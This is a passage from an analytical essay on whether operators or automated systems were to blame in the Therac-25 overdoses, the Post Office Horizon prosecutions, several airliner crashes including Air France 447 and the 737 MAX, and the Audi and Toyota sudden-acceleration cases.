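The Therac-20 contained the software error behind the Tyler accidents, but it had hurt nobody because independent circuits stopped the beam from turning on. Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiation therapy centre in Chicago, had long noticed that fuses and breakers on his Therac-20 tripped when a new class of students started using it, sometimes three times a week and then not again for months. After hearing about Tyler, he experimented with the odd ways in which students edited prescriptions, and found that certain sequences triggered the error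 and blew the fuses.

The Therac-20's good record made its software look safer than it was, because that record depended on both the software and the machine's protective circuits. AECL reused some of the software in the Therac-25 without keeping all of the circuits. Its quality assurance manager apparently did not know that the Therac-25 used Therac-20 routines. A clinic in Vancouver had added its own interlock, which AECL called redundant at a users' meeting in 1986, though the users disagreed.

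The final repairs included a hardware circuit that shut off the beam after one excessive pulse, and a separate sensor for the turntable. The consultant in Hamilton had recommended such a sensor in September 1985. The sensor would probably have stopped the 1987 Yakima overdose, where the turntable was in the wrong position. The pulse circuit looks more important for Tyler, because the turntable there had moved to the position that the corrected prescription called for.

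### Why operators pressed "proceed"

A radiation therapist at one clinic reported that the machine produced an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. Most faults did not involve patient safety, and operators could clear a pause by pressing one key. Many error messages were just the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64. According to an FDA memorandum, the operator's manual did not mention the codes, and the maintenance manual listed them without explanation. An operator involved in one of the overdoses testified that she had become insensitive to the messages. Her instructors had told her about "so many safety mechanisms" that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible.

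Under those conditions, operators had learned from using the machine to press "P". The display was also misleading, because a low reading suggested that the patient still needed the rest of the dose. Pressing the key caused the first Tyler patient to be hit by the beam a second time, but it could not have caused the initial overdose. A machine that locked after a dose fault would have prevented the second hit whatever the operator did.

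The clinics also shared some of the blame. The Tyler clinic treated a patient when neither monitor was working. Operators had reasonably complained that retyping every setting took too long, and the quicker data entry that followed exposed the Tyler fault. Miller concluded that making a machine as easy as possible to use can conflict with making it safe. Leveson and Turner object to "human error" as an explanation because the label can apply to almost every factor in an accident, including the designer's decisions.

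### AECL's safety figures

AECL analysed the machine's safety in March 1983 with a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from an accident to the failures that could produce it. The analysis gave a probability of 10⁻¹¹ that the computer would select the wrong energy, and 4 × 10⁻⁹ that it would select the wrong mode. Neither figure came with a justification. They seem absurdly low, and a generous test bears this out. Suppose the second figure is a rate per hour, and that all eleven machines ran 2,000 hours a year for four years:

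11 × 2,000 × 4 × (4 × 10⁻⁹) ≈ 0.00035 expected failures

The two Tyler accidents alone exceed this figure by a factor of more than 5,000. The figure may still have been roughly right for the failures it covered. AECL's analysis explicitly excluded any remaining programming errors and attributed computer mistakes to faulty components and random disturbances, but the Tyler overdoses came from faulty code running on working components.

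Testing could not have supported such a number either. AECL's quality assurance manager told users that the software had been tested for 2,700 hours, then clarified that he meant 2,700 hours of use. Even 2,700 hours without a failure would show with 95% confidence only that failures occurred less than about once every 900 hours, by the usual statistical rule of dividing three by the hours observed.

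AECL's claim of a 100,000-fold improvement after Hamilton has a similar flaw. Leveson and Turner guess that AECL multiplied the microswitch's failure probability, typically about 10⁻⁵, by those of other safeguards. That might be fair for the switch, but the machine's total risk is the sum of the risks from every cause. If the switches and the software each caused one accident in 10,000 treatments, making the switches perfect would only halve the number of accidents.

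A later AECL analysis assigned software events a "generic failure rate" of 10⁻⁴ per hour, which the company justified by the machine's past performance. At 2,000 hours a year per machine, this means about 2.2 events a year across the fleet. Six overdoses in about 20 months work out at 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, so the rate is of the right order of magnitude as an overall average. *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, a sidebar to Leveson and Turner's article, criticises AECL for applying the same rate to every kind of software fault. In any case, a lethal fault at that rate would be intolerable without another safeguard. AECL's analysis did lead to ten hardware changes, including interlocks that worked without the computer.

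### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

At Tyler, a patient's burns were evidence that the dose display was wrong. Sub-postmasters, who run Post Office branches in the United Kingdom, had much less evidence to offer when Horizon, accounting software from Fujitsu, showed that money was missing. The Post Office, which could bring its own prosecutions, accused them of theft and false accounting. A change in English law made these prosecutions easier. Until 2000, prosecutors who relied on computer evidence had to show that the computer had been working properly. After Parliament repealed that rule, courts presumed that it had been unless there was evidence to the contrary, and Fujitsu and the Post Office held the best of that evidence.

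Counts of the convictions differ. City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system* reports the public inquiry's finding that there were about 1,000 prosecutions and all but 50 to 60 ended in conviction. It also says about 236 people were imprisoned. Rowe, in *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe*, gives more than 700 convictions between 1999 and 2015, which probably leaves out cases brought by other prosecutors. A 2024 Act of Parliament had quashed 611 convictions by 2026, according to The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from ‘re-traumatising’ redress system* (2026).

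A group of 555 sub-postmasters took the Post Office to the High Court. In December 2019, some twenty years after the prosecutions began, the court found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls in branch accounts, and had done so. AECL had told Yakima that its operator was not at fault, whereas the Post Office had its operators convicted. Those convictions partly explain the longer delay, since each guilty verdict made the accounts look more trustworthy.

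Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who chairs the public inquiry, published his first volume in July 2025. He found that Fujitsu employees had known about Horizon's defects and that Post Office officials should have known. The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers* reports that he also saw a "real possibility" that 13 suicides were connected with the scandal. In *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, Williams (2026) said he would publish the five remaining volumes together. He was still warning people he intended to criticise, and the work would take some more months. The volumes had not appeared by late November 2026. By then, Rowe reports, police were focusing on 15 suspects and had interviewed 12 of them under caution, but had not yet submitted files for a decision on charges.

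## Were the pilots or the cockpit automation at fault in airline crashes?

Pilots made mistakes in most of the crashes described here, and cockpit design made several of those mistakes more likely or harder to notice. Unlike a Therac-25 operator, who could do nothing about the first burst of radiation, a pilot can usually take over from an autopilot. Manufacturers and regulators count on this when they judge how dangerous a fault is. If a fault occurs and the pilot takes over badly, the accident looks like pilot error.

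In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) explained why taking over from an automatic system is harder than it sounds. She argued that designers who think operators are unreliable automate as much as possible, but designers also make mistakes, and they leave operators the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. Those tasks are usually watching the automatic system and stepping in when it fails.

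People are bad at monitoring automated systems. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. Alarms can replace this monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm is faulty.

Taking over from automation requires skills that fade without use. An experienced plant operator moves a process to a new level with a few small adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. After years of watching a machine do the work, the experienced operator may perform like a novice. Operators also need to know what the process has been doing. Some came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, whereas a pilot whose autopilot disconnects has only seconds. Because people take over when something has already gone wrong, they need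 more skill than usual. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automatic systems may need the most spending on operator training.

She was writing mainly about industrial plants, and she drew on other people's experiments rather than her own. Even if her argument is right, automation could still make flying safer overall, since an autopilot can prevent many small errors and still leave pilots less prepared for a rare emergency.

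### One window, two meanings

Automation also makes possible a newer kind of mistake called mode confusion, in which an operator believes a system is in one mode when it is in another. A command that looks correct then has the wrong effect. Chapanis could give two wartime levers different shapes, but that remedy doesn't work when one knob has different functions in different modes.

On 20 January 1992 an Airbus A320 operated by the French airline Air Inter was approaching Strasbourg at night. Its pilots could command a descent as an angle in degrees or as a vertical speed in feet per minute. They used the same knob and display window for both, and a button switched between them. According to *Airbus A320-111*, an account by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), "-3.3" in that window meant an angle of 3.3 degrees and "-33" meant 3,300 feet per minute. The captain had mentioned 3.3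 degrees when he briefed the approach. The aircraft descended at 3,300 feet per minute and hit a mountain about 45 seconds later, killing 87 of the 96 people aboard.

The two commands differ by a factor of about four. Over level ground,

descent rate = ground speed × tan(descent angle)

The proper descent rate was about 800 feet per minute, which at an angle of 3.3 degrees implies a ground speed of about 137 knots. At that speed, a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute produces an angle of more than 13 degrees.

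Nobody proved that the crew had confused the modes. The French Commission of Investigation's *Direct Causes of the Accident* (2022), which the FAA has put online in English, called it "quite probable" that the crew either misunderstood the mode or set the wrong number. It considered a fault in the control unit very improbable, although a unit with a fault that corrupted the chosen value was found eight months after the crash.

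Whatever set off the descent, the crew failed to notice it, even though the nose was abnormally low and the speed was rising. The two pilots had barely talked to each other, had skipped many of the required callouts, and were concentrating on lining up with the runway because of a late change of approach. The aircraft also had no ground proximity warning system, which sounds an alarm when an aircraft is about to fly into terrain. Air Inter had decided against the system after trials in the 1970s produced many false alarms, and French rules did not require it. By the time of the crash, about 95% of the aircraft covered by the international standard had one.

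The active mode was displayed right next to the number, so a careful crew would arguably have caught the mistake. The inquiry accepted that the crew had performed poorly, but the Commission of Investigation's *Recommendations Relating to the Ergonomics of the Aircraft-Crew Interface* (2022) also concluded that the control's design seemed inherently to encourage mix-ups, and that cross-checking could break down again in other crews whatever their training. The display now adds two zeros to vertical speed, so 3,300 feet per minute appears as "-3300".

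This was one of the quicker acknowledgements. The Commission of Investigation's *Recommendations Concerning the Crew* (2022) records that by 20 February 1992, a month after the crash, the French regulator had warned airlines about confusing the two modes.

### Air France 447

Air France flight 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on 31 May 2009 with 228 people aboard. Shortly after 2 a.m. UTC the captain went to rest, leaving two copilots in charge of the Airbus A330 at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic. The pilot flying had 2,936 hours of experience, less than half his colleague's total.

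Ice crystals then probably blocked the Pitot probes, tubes that measure the pressure of the oncoming air so that computers can work out the aircraft's speed. The BEA's *Final Report* (2012), by the French air accident investigation bureau, gives the sequence from the flight recorders:

| Time (UTC) | Aircraft and instruments | Crew |
|---|---|---|
| 02:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects, then the automatic thrust. The left-hand speed display falls from about 275 knots to 60. The stall warning sounds briefly, twice | The pilot flying takes the controls and pulls the nose up |
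| 02:10:16 | The nose rises to 11 degrees within about ten seconds | The other copilot says "we've lost the speeds", and soon asks his colleague several times to descend |
| 02:10:36 | The left-hand speed display is correct again, at 223 knots. The aircraft is near 37,000 feet and still climbing | The pilot flying has pushed the nose down several times, but not enough to stop the climb |
| 02:10:51 | The stall warning starts again and sounds for 54 seconds | The pilot flying selects full thrust and pulls the nose up |
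| 02:11:42 | The measured speeds become invalid and the stall warning stops. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet per minute | The captain returns to the cockpit |
| About 02:12:17 | The speeds become valid and the stall warning returns | The pilot flying pushes the nose down |
| 02:14:28 | The aircraft hits the sea | Neither copilot has ever mentioned the stall warning |

A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when its angle to the oncoming air (the angle of attack) is too steep. Pilots recover by lowering the nose. The A330's computers normally prevent a pilot from raising the nose far enough to stall, but when the measured speeds disagreed, the computers switched to a set of control rules called alternate law, which lacks that protection. On most aircraft, a pilot who is slowing towards a stall has to pull harder and harder on the controls, and so can feel the stall approaching.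 In alternate law, the A330 can slow down and stall with nobody touching the stick.

The stall warning relied on angle-of-attack readings, which the computers rejected whenever the measured speed was below 60 knots. The warning therefore went silent when the aircraft was deep in the stall. Lowering the nose, which was the right thing to do, made the readings valid and set off the warning again, while raising the nose stopped it. At least twice, the pilot seems to have responded to the returning warning by pulling back on the stick.

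This is awful design, but it probably didn't cause the crash. The warning had already sounded correctly for 54 seconds before the first long silence, and the BEA thought that by the time the captain returned it was doubtless too late to recover. But the silences made the situation much harder for him to understand. The instrument readings were strange anyway. In the last recorded data, the aircraft's ground speed was 107 knots, or about 10,800 feet per minute, and its rate of descent was almost the same. Ignoring wind, it was falling at about 45 degrees with its nose pointing 16 degrees above the horizon.

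The case against the pilots rests mostly on the first minute. Neither engine had failed, all the control surfaces worked, and the left-hand display showed the wrong speed for only 29 seconds. Holding the existing pitch and thrust would have kept the aircraft flying. There was a procedure for unreliable airspeed, but neither copilot called for it, even though one had said aloud that the speeds were lost.

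However, the BEA found that other crews who lost their airspeed readings in earlier cases had also failed to apply the procedure and had tended to dismiss the stall warning as false. The two copilots had never practised the procedure, or flying by hand, at high altitude. The computers had detected that the airspeed readings disagreed, but the cockpit screens did not display this, and the messages that did appear did not help the crew identify the problem. No instrument displayed the angle of attack. The flight directors, two green guidance bars on the pilots' main displays, kept disappearing and reappearing, and may at times have directed the pilot to raise the nose.

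Airbus, Air France and the European regulator knew that the airspeed probes on flight 447 could ice up. Air France had begun to replace them, and the first aircraft with the new model was ready on 30 May, the day before flight 447 took off. The regulator had decided not to require the replacement. All three relied on crews to manage a temporary loss of airspeed readings, even though reports from earlier flights suggested that crews often didn't follow the procedure.

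The BEA's sequence of events included the pilots' inappropriate control inputs and their failure to recognise the stall. It also concluded that the design of the stall warning and the training airlines gave pilots did not reliably lead pilots to respond as safety required. It made 41 recommendations, covering training, cockpit displays, certification and search and rescue. French law separates such investigations from questions of blame, so the BEA did not say who should be held responsible for the deaths.

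### Seventeen years to a conviction

Prosecutors put Air France and Airbus on trial for involuntary manslaughter in 2022 but then asked the court to acquit them, which it did in April 2023. According to an AFP report, Boursorama's *Crash du Rio-Paris* (2026), the court found that the companies had been careless and negligent but saw no proof of a certain causal link with the crash. It still held them liable under civil law, which has a different standard.

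The prosecutors appealed anyway and changed their position. On 26 November 2025, they asked for convictions (Bir, 2026). They argued that the companies' faults had certainly contributed to the crash, despite the pilots' errors in the final minutes (Zougmore, 2026, *Crash du Rio-Paris*).

On 21 May 2026 the Paris appeal court convicted Air France and Airbus of manslaughter and fined each €225,000, the maximum. It held them "solely and entirely responsible for the crash", according to ETV Bharat's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026), another AFP report. Airbus had underestimated how serious the probe failures were and had not properly informed the airlines. Air France had not trained its pilots for the danger or adequately informed them of it. The presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said the pilots had gone as far as their abilities allowed and that "nothing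 can be held against them".

The companies deny any criminal fault. Airbus argued that the crew had acted erratically and made bad decisions while the aircraft was stalling. After the ruling, its lawyer said the decision had nothing to do with justice, the law or safety. The convictions are not final, because both companies have since announced appeals to the Cour de cassation, France's highest criminal court (Dagouret, 2026, *Vol AF447*). That court reviews points of law and does not rehear the evidence.

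The two courts disagreed mainly about whether a pilot's mistake breaks the chain of causes between a company's fault and a crash. If it does, a company can escape criminal liability for almost any fault that a better crew would have survived. Madec said the lower court had overlooked the causal chain in which the pilots acted, so in her court's view their actions were part of it. The BEA's evidence about earlier crews supports her, because when several crews have misread the same kind of failure, the next crew's confusion is foreseeable.

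"Solely and entirely" makes more sense as a judgement about who should answer for the deaths than as a description of how the crash happened. The climb was one of the causes, and the appeal court did not rule out pilot errors. The French pilots' union SNPL, which had joined the case as a civil party, made the more modest claim that the accident could not be put down to the pilots alone, according to TourMaG's *Crash du vol AF447* (2026). Elish also uses this crash as an example of a moral crumple zone.

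### What Boeing expected of 737 MAX pilots

The automation on the Boeing 737 MAX kept counteracting the pilots, whereas on Air France 447 it had stopped and left them to fly. The MAX's engines were larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled at high angles of attack. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to compensate. MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down, and it relied on only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors.

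If that sensor read too high, MCAS pushed the nose down in ordinary flight. It could move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time. A pilot could reverse this with a switch on the control column, but MCAS could start again five seconds later. Boeing did not describe MCAS in the pilots' manual.

Boeing assumed that pilots would treat any such tail movement as a runaway stabiliser, an emergency for which they had memorised a checklist, and would react within a few seconds. The last resort was to flip two switches that cut the electric power to the tail's trim motor. A US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's own test pilots had needed more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012, and had called the result catastrophic. Accident investigators at the NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing had tested how pilots responded to the tail movement alone, without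 the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off at the same time.

On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air crew encountered this fault on a flight from Bali to Jakarta. With help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, they used the cutout switches and landed safely. The next morning a different crew took off in the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor. The captain reversed MCAS more than twenty times, then handed control to the first officer. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

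The safe landing became the main argument against the second crew. After Indonesian investigators published a preliminary report in November, Boeing pointed out that the earlier crew had used the runaway stabiliser procedure and that the investigators had not said whether the crew of the fatal flight had. The earlier flight did show that the fault was survivable, but one successful crew with three pilots in the cockpit is weak evidence that an ordinary crew of two would manage, especially if nobody had told them the system existed.

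Some people blamed foreign pilots more generally. At a congressional hearing in May 2019, after the second crash, Sam Graves, the senior Republican on the House transport committee, argued that pilots trained in the United States would have handled the emergencies. Internal Boeing messages released in January 2020 complicate that argument, because they show that Lion Air wanted simulator training for its MAX pilots in 2017. A Boeing employee mocked the airline as stupid for wanting the training, and Boeing talked the airline out of it.

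Indonesia's final report, in October 2019, attributed the crash to a wider range of causes: the design of MCAS, the assumptions about how pilots would react, information missing from the manual, a badly calibrated replacement sensor, poor maintenance records and the crew's handling of the emergency.

### The FAA's estimate between the crashes

In November 2018, nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to tell pilots what a faulty sensor could do and which checklist to use. In December, its engineers calculated that the MAX fleet could still have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime of roughly 45 years if the software wasn't changed. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the change.

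Fifteen crashes in 45 years is an average of one every three years, for a fleet that the FAA expected to grow to several thousand aircraft. The second crash came 19 weeks after the first, when fewer than 400 of the aircraft were in service.

Part of the trouble was an assumption that only about one crew in 100 would fail to cope with the fault. MCAS is known to have misfired in this way on three airline flights, counting the second crash, and two of the three crews lost control. If the true failure rate had been one in 100, the chance of at least two losses in three flights would have been

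3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or about 1 in 3,400. Three flights are a tiny sample, and two of them involved the same aircraft and sensor. Even so, the real failure rate was almost certainly much higher than 1%.

The second crash was Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which left Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019 with 157 people aboard. A sensor failed just after take-off, and MCAS pushed the nose down. This crew did flip the cutout switches, as the new instructions required. But the engines were still at take-off power, and the aircraft was soon too fast for the pilots to turn the manual wheel that moves the tail. They switched the electric power back on, MCAS activated again, and the aircraft crashed, killing everyone aboard.

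The crew could have reduced thrust, and the NTSB and the BEA both objected that Ethiopia's final report, published in December 2022, paid too little attention to the pilots' performance. But Boeing and the FAA had relied on the cutout switches as the remedy, and the crew crashed even though they had used them.

Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide within days, with the FAA among the last to act. On 4 April 2019, just over five months after the Lion Air crash, Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, acknowledged that bad sensor data had activated MCAS on both flights and said that it was Boeing's job to remove the risk. Boeing had arguably acknowledged the fault in a bulletin on 6 November 2018, eight days after the Lion Air crash, but the bulletin did not name MCAS and treated the fault as something pilots could handle with an existing checklist. The redesigned software, a feasible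 alternative that did not depend on finding better pilots, compares the two sensors and normally acts only once each time the angle of attack is too high.

### Air India 171

The cause of the Air India flight 171 crash is still unsettled. The Boeing 787 took off from Ahmedabad for London on 12 June 2025 and crashed seconds later, killing 241 of the 242 people aboard and 19 on the ground. About three seconds after it left the runway, the two engine fuel switches went from "run" to "cutoff", one second apart. Hindustan Times' *Why did AI 171's fuel switches move to cutoff?* (2026) summarises the preliminary report that India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau released a month after the crash. One pilot asked the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other said he had not. Within 10 to 14 seconds both switches were back at "run" and the engines had begun to restart, but the aircraft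 was too low to recover.

The AAIB did not say which pilot had spoken which words, or why the switches had changed position. The exchange is weaker evidence than it may seem, because one would expect a denial from a pilot who had not touched the switches, from one who had moved them without realising it, and from one who had moved them deliberately and was lying.

In July 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported, citing people familiar with American officials' early assessment, that the recording suggested the captain had moved the switches. The AAIB has not confirmed this leaked assessment. Jennifer Homendy, the NTSB's chair, called such reports premature and speculative. The captain's father has asked India's Supreme Court for an independent investigation. He says AAIB officials who visited his home implied that his son had cut off the fuel, according to Hindustan Times' *Investigation into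 Air India crash that killed 260 in final stage* (2026).

Two main technical causes have been suggested. The first concerns the locks that keep the fuel switches from moving by accident. In 2018 the FAA warned that some Boeing 737s had switches with the locking feature disengaged, and recommended inspecting other models, including the 787. But the Indian government told Parliament on 29 July 2026 that investigators had found nothing abnormal in the locking mechanism, as the news agency IANS reported in *Air India Crash* (2026). The manufacturer was still examining the thrust control module, the cockpit unit that contains the switches, at its Seattle facility.

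The second suggestion is an electrical fault. The Federation of Indian Pilots wrote to the AAIB on 29 November 2026 about an electrical fire on the same aircraft in January 2022. The federation said specialists should examine the fire independently, but that it was not claiming the fire had necessarily contributed to the crash, according to Eastern Eye's *Pilots' body says Air India crash jet suffered electrical failure in 2022* (2026). The airline reportedly replaced the damaged power panel in 2022, according to NDTV's *अहमदाबाद क्रैश से 3 साल पहले ही जल गया था AI-171*, a report in Hindi.

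An electrical explanation would have to account for why both switches registered "cutoff" a second apart, why both later registered "run", and why one pilot immediately thought the other had cut off the fuel. The public evidence therefore suggests that somebody in the cockpit moved the switches. It doesn't establish who did or whether he meant to, and a slip would raise different questions about the switch design than a deliberate act would.

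The government told the Supreme Court on 18 November 2026 that the investigation was in its final stage. It has not set a date for the final report.

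## Did the cars accelerate by themselves, or did drivers press the wrong pedal?

Drivers had pressed the wrong pedal in most of the cases that investigators could check. Trapped floor mats did keep some Toyotas running at full power, and a jury blamed software for one fatal crash. But in the typical report, a car shoots forward in a driveway or car park and the driver is certain that the brake did nothing. The driver has usually turned out to have pressed the accelerator by mistake, an error called pedal misapplication. Investigations have largely supported this finding, unlike the case against the 737 MAX pilots, but it still gave engineers good reasons to change the cars.

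### The Audi 5000

The Audi 5000 was a German luxury saloon that went on sale in the United States in the late 1970s. Owners complained that it accelerated at full power when they shifted out of "park", and that braking didn't stop it. By 1987 one in every 170 had been in a sudden-acceleration accident, according to figures from the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, in Multinational Monitor (1987). The government's figure was similar, at 556 accidents per 100,000 cars, or one in 180, as of October 1988 (Pollard and Sussman, 1989, *An Examination of Sudden Acceleration*). The highest comparable rate for any other model was 28 per 100,000.

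On 23 November 1986 the CBS programme *60 Minutes* broadcast a report on the car. According to a summary by IRE, an American association of investigative journalists, the report accused the manufacturer of blaming drivers while quietly recalling engine parts. The film showed an Audi lurching forward from a standstill. A consultant working for people suing Audi had drilled a hole in the transmission and pumped in fluid under pressure. The Wall Street Journal's *Manufacturing the Audi Scare* (1989), a partisan opinion piece, says the consultant used air instead, and that viewers could not see the apparatus.

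The demonstration did use a real way to open the throttle. Pollard and Sussman calculated that the transmission in the 1978 to 1983 cars could open the throttle if an unbalanced pressure of at least 117 pounds per square inch acted on one of its valves. But that would have required several simultaneous failures, which would have been permanent and easy to find afterwards. Investigators found no sign of them in the cars that owners complained about.

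CBS had a better point about the recalls. While Volkswagen of America, the importer, maintained that drivers were pressing the wrong pedal, it modified the accelerator in 1982 to keep it clear of the floor mat, raised the brake pedal with a plate in 1983, and began replacing some of the valves that controlled idling speed in 1986. The first two changes make sense even if drivers were pressing the wrong pedal.

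### Could the engine overpower the brakes?

In October 1987, NHTSA commissioned an independent review from a Department of Transportation research centre in Massachusetts, where Pollard and Sussman worked. They studied ten car models with the help of outside experts. They reasoned that a runaway of the kind drivers described required two things to go wrong at once. The engine had to produce nearly full power, and the car had to keep going when the driver wanted it to stop.

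Only the driver's foot or the cruise control could fully open the throttle, although a jammed linkage could hold it open. The researchers ran Audi cruise controls in an environmental chamber for several months, varying the temperature and voltage and exposing the controls to radio interference. Engineers also fired several hundred sparks, at up to 25,000 volts, around the engine and dashboard of each test car. None of these tests opened a throttle significantly.

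To test the brakes, the researchers simulated the worst cruise-control fault they could, let each car accelerate for two seconds, and pressed the brake pedal with 60 pounds of force. Both Audis stopped within 19 feet of where they had started, which showed that their brakes could overcome the engine at low speed. Some more powerful cars were much harder to stop at full throttle, and weaker drivers might not have been able to stop them. The researchers found no plausible way for brakes to fail completely and then recover before anyone inspected them.

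Almost none of the complaints involved manual cars, even though their engines and brakes were much the same as those in automatics. The driver of a manual car has to place both feet correctly to set off. Pollard and Sussman concluded that where nobody found a stuck throttle or a cruise-control fault, the driver must have pressed the accelerator, either instead of the brake or along with it.

This is an argument by elimination, so its strength depends on how complete the list of alternatives is. Belt (2025), in *NHTSA's 1989 Pollard and Sussman Report Concluding Pedal Confusion is the Cause*, still rejects the conclusion and disputes how NHTSA tested drivers' reports of ineffective brakes. However, a rival explanation has to account for the full power, the missing braking, and the lack of any trace of either, all of which a foot on the wrong pedal explains.

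### Why some cars had more pedal errors

Complaint rates differed between similar cars, which one would not expect if careless drivers were the only cause. Pollard and Sussman thought pedal design explained much of the difference. They clamped a device to the brake pedal that pressed the brake and accelerator together, then increased the vertical distance between the pedals' surfaces, called the offset, until the car moved. At a force of 40 pounds, most of the models with high complaint rates stayed still only while the offset was about an inch or less, and their pedals were no more than about two and a half inches apart sideways. In these cars, a driver could press both pedals with one foot, and it felt much like pressing the brake alone.

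The match between pedal layout and complaint rates was imperfect. The Honda Civic had similar pedals but few complaints, perhaps because its weaker engine gave drivers time to correct themselves. The Mercury Marquis had an above-average complaint rate despite a larger pedal offset.

Inexperience with the car seems to have contributed to the problem. Complaints fell steeply as mileage rose, and 44% of the Audi drivers had driven the car for less than six months, compared with 34% of drivers in accidents generally. Many buyers of imported luxury cars were used to big American cars with widely spaced pedals.

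The Audi also had an electronic fault. From 1984 its idle stabiliser, which adjusted the air supply to keep the engine turning over steadily, could malfunction and make the car surge. The surges researchers observed produced less than 0.3 g for less than two seconds. If the stabiliser's valve stayed fully open, they calculated, the car could reach 24 mph in about ten seconds. A push of about 22.5 pounds on the brake would counter 0.3 g, so a surge could not overpower a driver who was braking. But it could startle a driver into pressing the wrong pedal. Because the fault was intermittent, an inspection after the crash would probably miss it.

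Experimenters triggered unexpected acceleration in modified cars to see whether drivers would press the wrong pedal. In three series of tests with 331 people in all, they recorded four cases in which someone responded by pressing the accelerator. One driver in an Audi lost control so badly that the experimenter had to cut the engine. *Pedal Errors in Late-Model Automobiles* (Tomerlin and Vernoy, 1990) later reported 26 pedal errors in stationary tests and one on the road. Fourteen of the 26 were typical of unintended acceleration. These experiments show that people do press the wrong pedal, but not how often a surge came before a real Audi crash.

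Most drivers who complained were sure they had been braking, and many were presumably telling the truth as they remembered it. Pollard and Sussman suggested that in an emergency the brain may register the command it sent to the foot rather than what the foot did. A driver who meant to brake but hit the accelerator would then press harder when the car didn't slow down, and would later remember braking.

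### What the shift lock changed

In September 1986 Audi began fitting an automatic shift lock, which keeps the gear lever in "park" until the driver presses the brake. In January 1987 it extended the lock to every model year through a recall. By November 1988, the cumulative complaint rate for cars with the lock was about 60% lower than for cars without it.

The lock works by making the driver find the brake before the car can move, and by making this a habit. It does nothing to the engine or the throttle, so if the engines had been overpowering the brakes, the lock should have made little difference.

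But it doesn't rule out idle surges as the trigger. A driver whose foot is already on the brake can hold the car through a surge, so the lock would help whether the sequence began with a fault or a misplaced foot.

The 60% may also be too high. More cars had the lock as time went on, while complaints had peaked during the television coverage, so cars without it spent a larger share of their time on the road when people were most likely to complain. Owners who had the lock may also have been more willing to believe the problem was solved. Even so, the lock was cheap and had no obvious safety drawback. American law has required a similar interlock on new automatic cars since 2010, mainly to keep children from shifting them out of "park".

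### Toyota's four causes

Toyota introduced electronic throttle control on the Camry for the 2002 model year. Sensors in the accelerator pedal send voltages to a computer, which moves the throttle with a motor. Complaints about unintended acceleration followed, and the name covered several different problems. NHTSA's *Technical Assessment of Toyota Electronic Throttle Control (ETC) Systems* (2011) makes it possible to separate them:

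| Cause | What happens | Typical incident | Evidence by 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trapped floor mat | A loose mat holds down an accelerator that the driver has pressed to the floor | A long run at high speed, after the driver has sped up to overtake | NHTSA confirmed it, and Toyota recalled mats and pedals |
| Sticking pedal | Friction makes the pedal return slowly or not at all | The car keeps accelerating, usually at lower power | Toyota recalled 2.3 million cars, but NHTSA linked only one complaint to it |
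| Electronic fault | A false pedal signal opens the throttle | A jerk as the driver presses the accelerator | Investigators confirmed small throttle openings, but no large ones |
| Pedal misapplication | The driver presses the accelerator when meaning to brake | A surge while parking | NHTSA thought it the likely cause of nearly all the crashes it inspected |

A floor mat caused the crash that made the issue famous. On 28 August 2009, a Lexus ES350 on loan from a dealer ran out of control near San Diego, crashed and caught fire, killing four people. The car had a mat meant for a larger Lexus, and investigators found the accelerator fused to it after the fire. The brakes had severe heat damage, so this driver had clearly been braking. Three days earlier, another customer had reported the same problem with the same car after managing to free the pedal.

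The reassuring brake tests on the Audi don't apply to long, high-speed runaways. At full throttle, pumping the brakes can use up the vacuum that helps the driver press them, and a car already at high speed is much harder to stop. Some drivers also didn't know how to switch off an engine with a start button instead of a key. NHTSA did not think pressing the wrong pedal explained these incidents.

### What NASA could and could not exclude

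NHTSA asked NASA in 2010 to look for electronic causes. NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011) covers the pedal sensors, the throttle, electrical interference and the software. NASA's engineers examined the software with code-analysis tools, logic checking and simulation. They found no electronic cause of large throttle openings and no software flaw that would produce them.

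They did find that tin whiskers, tiny metal growths, could bridge conductors in one type of pedal sensor. This left a dead spot in the pedal's travel and then made the car jerk forward, but the throttle closed when the driver let go. A second type of sensor had a more worrying weakness. If two faults occurred in the right order, each with an electrical resistance in a narrow range, the throttle could open without the computer detecting a problem. David Gilbert, an academic researcher in Illinois, had demonstrated one such combination in a laboratory.

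NHTSA thought it very unlikely that pairs of sensor faults were making cars accelerate on the road without leaving a trouble code. Most pairs would fall outside the narrow range that escapes detection, and the computer would record a code, so even a few undetected runaways should be accompanied by many recorded codes. Investigators looked at 188 incidents involving this type of sensor and found no relevant codes and neither of the necessary faults. The argument is strong against faults in wiring and sensors but weaker against a software failure that leaves no code, and NASA's engineers cautioned that failing to prove a fault did not clear the system.

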